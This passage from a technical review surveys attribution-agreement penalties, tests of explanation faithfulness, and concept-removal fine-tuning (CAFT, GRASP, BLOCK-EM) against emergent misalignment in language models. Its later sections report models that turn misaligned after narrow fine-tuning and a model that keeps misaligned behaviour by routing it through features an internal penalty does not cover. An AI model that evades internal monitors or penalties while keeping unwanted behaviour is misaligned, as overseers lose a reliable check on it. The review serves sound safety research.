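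Neely and colleagues rejected that inference. A ranking captures only part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings can be equally faithful. When two words together reveal a contradiction between sentences, for example, it's unclear which should rank higher. They recommended diagnostic tests such as those in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), which include measuring how the model's performance changes as the highest-scoring words are removed. In a longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they instead advised practitioners to check whether explanations match human intuition, which tests plausibility.

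Their objection mostly weakens disagreement as evidence of a fault. Agreement can still be evidence of faithfulness if faithful explanations agree more often than unfaithful ones.

### What happens when training targets the sign

The strength of that evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{unfaithful})}\times\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

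As an invented example, suppose explanations agree 90% of the time when they are faithful and 30% of the time when they are unfaithful. A user who initially thought the two equally likely would become 75% confident that the explanations were faithful after seeing them agree. If training raised the two rates to 95% and 85%, the same user would become only 53% confident.

Training might also make more explanations faithful, as straightening the curve did. If it raised the faithful share from 50% to 70%, seeing agreement would raise a user's confidence from 70% to only 72%, so agreement would do little to help the user tell which explanations to trust. Disagreement would remain more informative. It would be three times as likely for an unfaithful explanation as for a faithful one, compared with seven times before training.

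Measuring the real rates would first require a measure of faithfulness, and existing measures can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this for several criteria, two of which apply to a selected set of words. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's confidence when only the selected words remain, and a smaller drop is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those words are removed, and a larger drop is better.

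Suppose a model rates "great, not bad" as 90% likely to be positive. It gives "great" alone 90%, "not bad" 80%, "great, bad" 50% and "not" alone 50%. (These figures are invented too.)

| Selected word | Drop when only it remains | Drop when it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0 points | 10 points |
| not | 40 points | 40 points |

"Great" is the better explanation when measured by sufficiency, and "not" is better when measured by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which measure to use, so people have to justify their choice by what the explanation is for.

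### How independent are held-out explainers?

One reply is that training targets only Grad and IntGrad, so agreement between other explainers should keep more of its value as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose agreement within a held-out pair still favoured faithfulness by 3 to 1, and that pair's errors were independent of the trained pair's. Agreement within both pairs would then favour faithfulness by about 3.4 to 1. If the held-out pair always made the same errors as the trained pair, its agreement would add nothing and the ratio would stay at 1.1 to 1.

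The explainers in the PEAR experiments fall somewhere between these extremes. SmoothGrad is the least independent because it averages Grad. SHAP uses no gradients, but it can fail in the same cases as IntGrad. Suppose SHAP fills in hidden features with zeros in the squared-difference example. Revealing $x_1$ then raises the output by 1 when it comes before $x_2$ and lowers it by 1 when it comes after, so the average is 0, the same misleading score that Grad and IntGrad give. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, so it would usually give both features a negative score and reveal the problem.

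Neely and colleagues had a similar problem when they averaged agreement across explainers. On one sentiment dataset, IntGrad and the SHAP variant built from it had a Kendall correlation of .97 for the recurrent network. They excluded such pairs from their averages because the algorithms' similarity inflated the result.

Following Han and colleagues' analysis, Schwarzschild and colleagues note that all the explainers they used approximate the model locally. Simplifying the model's function can therefore make many explainers agree at once, so the rise in agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME is only weak evidence that the network relies on different features. A held-out explainer also becomes less independent if a developer uses it to choose $\lambda$ or $\mu$.

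### Randomising the model's weights

Some explainers produce convincing heatmaps that barely depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the explanations. If a heatmap stays the same, it can't describe what the network learned. The paper randomises all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time. For $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, Grad returns $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights produce new scores.

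A related test compares explanations of networks trained on correct and shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the explainers in the original study fully passed both tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, among those that failed. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed on images containing several objects when each network had learned to classify a different object. Whether an explainer passes therefore depends partly on the task.

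Passing shows only that an explainer responds to the model. Grad responds to the weights but still misses the shortcut in the flat curve.

A developer could adapt the test to an agreement penalty by randomising the weights and measuring agreement again. In the earlier example, a ReLU network without bias terms has perfect agreement between Grad and the average gradient from a zero baseline, whatever its weights. The agreement therefore comes from the architecture and carries no information about what the network learned.

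### Removing features and retraining

Another way to test an explanation is to remove the features it ranks highest and see how much accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall just because the altered inputs look unlike the training data. To avoid this, remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the features from both the training and test data and trains a new network. If the explainer found the useful features, the new network should do badly. Many popular explainers did no better than random rankings on this test.

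Cai and colleagues trace much of this result to negative attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so strongly negative ones stay in the data, and these can still be informative. Suppose two classes are tied, and a feature adds 0.5 to the correct class's logit and 1.5 to the other's. The probability of the correct class falls from 50% to 27%, so the feature gets a negative attribution for that probability. A retrained network can still use it to recognise the class.

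One correction is to remove features in order of their absolute scores. Another is to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest and retrain, so that higher accuracy means a better explanation. Cai and colleagues make the test about 100 times faster by retraining only the network's final layer on 10% of the training data. The table combines two of these tests by showing the area between the accuracy curves for keeping the most important features and for removing them. Higher values are better.

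| Data and network | Grad | SmoothGrad | IntGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10 photographs | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin Transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Under ROAR, all three explainers did worse than random on the first three datasets. With the corrected tests, IntGrad came first everywhere except on the Transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that long flat stretches on the path, or cancelling effects as in the squared-difference example, lowered its scores there.

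The correction isn't entirely neutral. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect IntGrad to do best, and they count its success in the small experiments as support for their tests. They also replace removed features with IntGrad's baseline, which may favour IntGrad.

Grad scored close to zero or below on every photograph dataset. An agreement penalty can be met by changing either explanation, so training could make Grad more informative or IntGrad less so. Running the corrected tests on ordinary and penalised networks would help distinguish these outcomes, but it would not identify a shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, keeping only the grey patch would preserve accuracy on test images with the same patches, so an explanation that highlighted the patch would score well.

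Rawal and colleagues propose a test, AXE, that doesn't require altering inputs. It measures how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output across real data, and they report that it detects an attack of the kind described earlier. But a feature the model doesn't use can still predict its output if it correlates with one the model does use. AXE therefore can't reliably tell whether a model relies on a shortcut or on a robust feature that usually accompanies it.

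### Planting features of known importance

Researchers who build a feature into the data can compare its attributions with its actual effect. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks*, for example, only one object in each image determined the label, and the heatmaps highlighted that object.

Even when researchers know which feature determines the label, they also have to change the planted feature and check that the model's outputs change. Rawal and colleagues warn that many evaluations reward an explanation for highlighting the "correct" part of an image whether or not the model used it. Jukić and colleagues point out that planting words in a sentence reveals the true importance of only those words, not of the rest of the sentence.

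PEAR's junk features can't reveal whether a model relies on something its explanations leave out. Testing for this requires a planted shortcut. A developer could train networks with and without the penalty, then scramble the shortcut in the test data and measure how much accuracy falls. If the penalty lowers the shortcut's attribution but accuracy falls as much as it does without the penalty, the explanations have become misleading. If the penalty lowers the attribution, accuracy falls less, and accuracy on the scrambled data is higher, the network has learned to rely on better features.

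## Can these penalties be used on large language models?

Attribution penalties have helped small text classifiers perform better on data from new sources. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the penalty is harder to define and takes more compute. The closest recent work on these models constrains concepts inside the network rather than attributions to input words.

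### Group names in hate-speech detection

Hate-speech classifiers often treat words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as evidence of hate, whatever the rest of the sentence says. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalised the attributions of 25 such words in BERT, a Transformer for text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

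Here $S$ is the set of group names, and $\phi(w)$ is how much the hate score falls when padding replaces the word $w$. The occlusion explainer measures this drop in the original sentence, while the SOC (Sampling and Occlusion) explainer averages it over versions in which a language model has rewritten the nearby words.

The difference matters because a group name can be part of a hateful statement. Suppose the name adds 2 to the score when it appears beside an insult and nothing otherwise, and 5% of the rewritten versions contain an insult. In an insulting post, occlusion then gives the name a score of 2 and SOC gives it 0.1. Squaring these scores gives penalties of 4 and 0.01, so the SOC penalty still lets the model combine the name with its context.

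The researchers trained on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab. They tested on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned the groups. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent.

| Training | F1, Gab posts | Accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 |
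| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The stronger SOC penalty matched word removal on the news articles and kept F1 about 3 points higher. On Gab, the strongly penalised model flagged more posts than the ordinary model did, finding more of the hateful ones (69.4% instead of 66.8%) and raising more false alarms. Its result on the articles therefore isn't explained by flagging less of everything, which would also improve a model's score there.

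### Highlighted words and unfamiliar datasets

Kennedy and colleagues knew which words caused the problem. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested a more general penalty, which compares a model's attributions with the words that people highlighted as supporting the correct label. They trained a Transformer on short film reviews and tested it on other kinds of review. For a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they trained on one dataset and tested on another.

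The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1 for inference, in percent, averaged over three runs. The "absolute error" penalty pushes each word's score towards 1 or 0. The "order" penalty only requires highlighted words to score higher than the rest.

| Penalty | Short film reviews (familiar) | Products | Restaurants | Long film reviews | Inference (familiar) | Inference (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
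| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient times Input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient times Input, order | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |

The order penalty had the best score on the new inference data, but on all three new kinds of review it did worse than no penalty. A developer would not have noticed this problem from accuracy on the familiar reviews, which stayed between 93.8% and 94.9% for all 18 penalties that Joshi and colleagues tried.

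The highlights can take little effort to produce. Marking every word that appears in a list of sentiment words worked about as well on the new reviews as having people annotate each review. Joshi and colleagues also estimate that 30 minutes of highlighting, enough for 16 reviews, helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling 615 more reviews. They suggest that the added labels shifted the training data because different annotators wrote them, and this would make highlighting look better than it is.

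Some of the results are erratic. When the researchers randomly chose which reviews to highlight, accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4% with 5% of the training set highlighted, 86.2% with 15% and 89.8% with 50%. The unpenalised model's accuracy on these reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across its three runs, so chance probably explains part of this variation. The main comparisons also lack a version with random highlights. Shrestha and colleagues used that control to show that image annotations added nothing in visual question answering.

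### One explanation for every output token

A classifier has one output to explain. A language model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has $T$ tokens, and its log probability is a sum:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A developer could explain the whole sum, but a prompt word that adds 2 to one output token's term and subtracts 2 from another's would then score 0, because the effects cancel. Explaining each output token separately avoids this, but a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer then produce 50,000 scores per explainer. Sarpong and Commey add the option of explaining whether the answer is correct.

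For a language model, a feature could be a token, a sentence, a retrieved document or a worked example in the prompt. Single tokens are the easiest to score, but many are fragments of words and mean little alone.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Sarpong and Commey consider IntGrad too computationally demanding to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters, even when it isn't used in training. With 50 points on IntGrad's path, PEAR's penalty needs 51 input gradients per training example. Applying the penalty separately to each of 100 output tokens would take 5,100 input gradients, and training would have to differentiate through all of them.

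Some options, such as expected gradients, need less compute. Penalties based on occlusion, like Kennedy and colleagues', compare model outputs and so need no second derivatives. The compute required therefore limits the choice of explainers more than it rules out a penalty. The problem of choosing an output and features is harder to avoid, because the choice can change how much the explainers seem to agree.

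### Disagreement about news summaries

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, measured disagreement between explainers on two summarization models. They used 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries and 500 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with longer ones. The explainers were LIME, DeepLIFT, attention and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines. The researchers combined the token scores into one score for each sentence of the article.

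On the BBC articles, the rank correlation was .64 between attention and DeepLIFT but only .10 between attention and LIME. On the longer articles, the highest correlation was .44, between attention and Gradient SHAP. Across the two datasets, pairwise rank agreement ranged from .54, which is close to chance, to .75.

Aswani and Shetty then grouped each article's sentences by meaning and explained a separate summary of each group. This raised agreement about the top four sentences, for example from .33 to .67 for attention and Gradient SHAP on the longer articles. They conclude that segmenting reduces disagreement, at least on measures like this one.

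Choosing from fewer sentences could produce the same increase by chance. Two random top-four lists from a 30-sentence article share 13% of their sentences on average, while two from a six-sentence group share 67%. Rank correlation, which isn't inflated by short lists, did not improve. For attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles, it fell from .64 to .43. An agreement penalty that compared the top few sentences within short passages could therefore start from a high score that mostly reflects chance overlap.

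### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Language models can also be explained in terms of internal concepts. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether a concept is present. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands, many of which people can name. A model can also generate a written explanation of its output, but this has no scores that a penalty could correlate. Developers who use any of these signals for oversight have reason to be wary of training on them, because training can make the signals less reliable as evidence.

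Internal concepts are useful when no input word carries the shortcut. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when they presented the same code as educational. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) interprets the effect as shortcut learning. Every training example combined insecure code with the persona of a malicious programmer, and the model learned both.

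Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. If the unit vector $d$ is the concept's direction and $h$ is an activation vector, the network continues with

$$h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

The result has no component along $d$, so the model has to learn the task without that direction. Someone must first identify the directions to remove. One version of CAFT finds candidates with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation, and another uses a sparse autoencoder.

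Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP, which needs no labelled concept. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, described by an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. It then discards that model and trains again from the start, removing the same pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

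Unlike CAFT, this leaves the concept in the activations, so the model can still use it as it did before fine-tuning. The table compares the methods on a model with 32 billion parameters. The last column is the share of held-out coding tasks on which the model wrote insecure code, the skill it was supposed to learn.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 93.9 |
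| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP | 0.0 | 92.3 |

CAFT with principal components removed most of the misalignment but lowered the task score by 9 points. These figures exclude incoherent answers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues included them, the ordinary model's misalignment rate was 59.1% and GRASP's was still zero. They don't report this rate for CAFT.

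Like Ross and colleagues' find-another-explanation, GRASP can block the wrong thing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the overlap between GRASP's pattern and the true shortcut is at least

$$1-\frac{2}{\rho\sqrt{r}}$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the shortcut's average gradient relative to the task's, and $r$ is the number of separate patterns the task is spread over. With $\rho=5$ and $r=16$, the overlap is at least 0.9. With both equal to 1, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing, so for a narrow task GRASP might remove the skill instead of the shortcut.

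GRASP's effect was less complete on ordinary human text. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of right-leaning answers to other political questions rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.40 with GRASP. The GRASP-trained model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for substance, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary fine-tuned model and 1.69 for the original model.

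### A penalty on internal features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a loss term, which makes their method closer in form to attribution regularisation. They first fine-tune a model until it becomes misaligned and look for sparse-autoencoder features whose activations changed. They keep a feature only if strengthening the change makes the original model misaligned and reversing it repairs the fine-tuned one. Training then starts again from the original model with the loss

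$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k-z_k^{0}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{0}-z_k\big)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $z_k^0$ is its activation in the original model. $K^+$ contains the features that rose with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fell. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, and it needs no second derivatives, because activations come directly from running the model.

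The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and 20 features from one layer. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A much stronger one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Using the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the training data contained other kinds of bad advice or vulnerable code. Averaged over six domains, one setting cut misalignment by 93% and lowered the model's success at its training task by about 4%.

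Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ran a control that many attribution studies lack. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activations changed, gave only part of the benefit, and sometimes little or none. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a similar contrast in ClinicalBERT, a small model for medical text, where blocking features related to data artefacts improved predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. In both cases, the gain depended on which features the researchers chose.

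### Misalignment that returned

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes over the data, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent its return. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's while the model generated its answer eliminated the misalignment. A new search found other features in the same layer that could control the misalignment, so the earlier layers had apparently learned to produce it through features the penalty did not cover.

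This is good evidence that a model can satisfy a penalty on its internals and still keep the unwanted behaviour, even when no one has designed an attack. The penalty acts on activations, which measure how strongly a feature is present, not how much the output depends on it. The steering tests established that dependence before training, but it changed as training continued. Adding the newly found features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw misalignment return in a similar way when they blocked a direction found with labelled answers, rising from 0.6% after one pass to 3.3% after two. With GRASP, it stayed at zero through three passes.

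### An agreement penalty on a language model

A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no test of an explainer agreement penalty on a large language model. The closest result on text is still from Jukić and colleagues, whose tying penalty raised explainer agreement in DistilBERT without using attributions in the loss.

A version of the penalty for internal concepts could compare a probe with a sparse-autoencoder feature for the same concept. This might make the concept easier to monitor, but, as with input features, the penalty would not discourage the model from using the concept.

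The financial-advice data from BLOCK-EM would suit a first experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning on it produces so many misaligned answers that even a modest effect of an agreement penalty should be visible.
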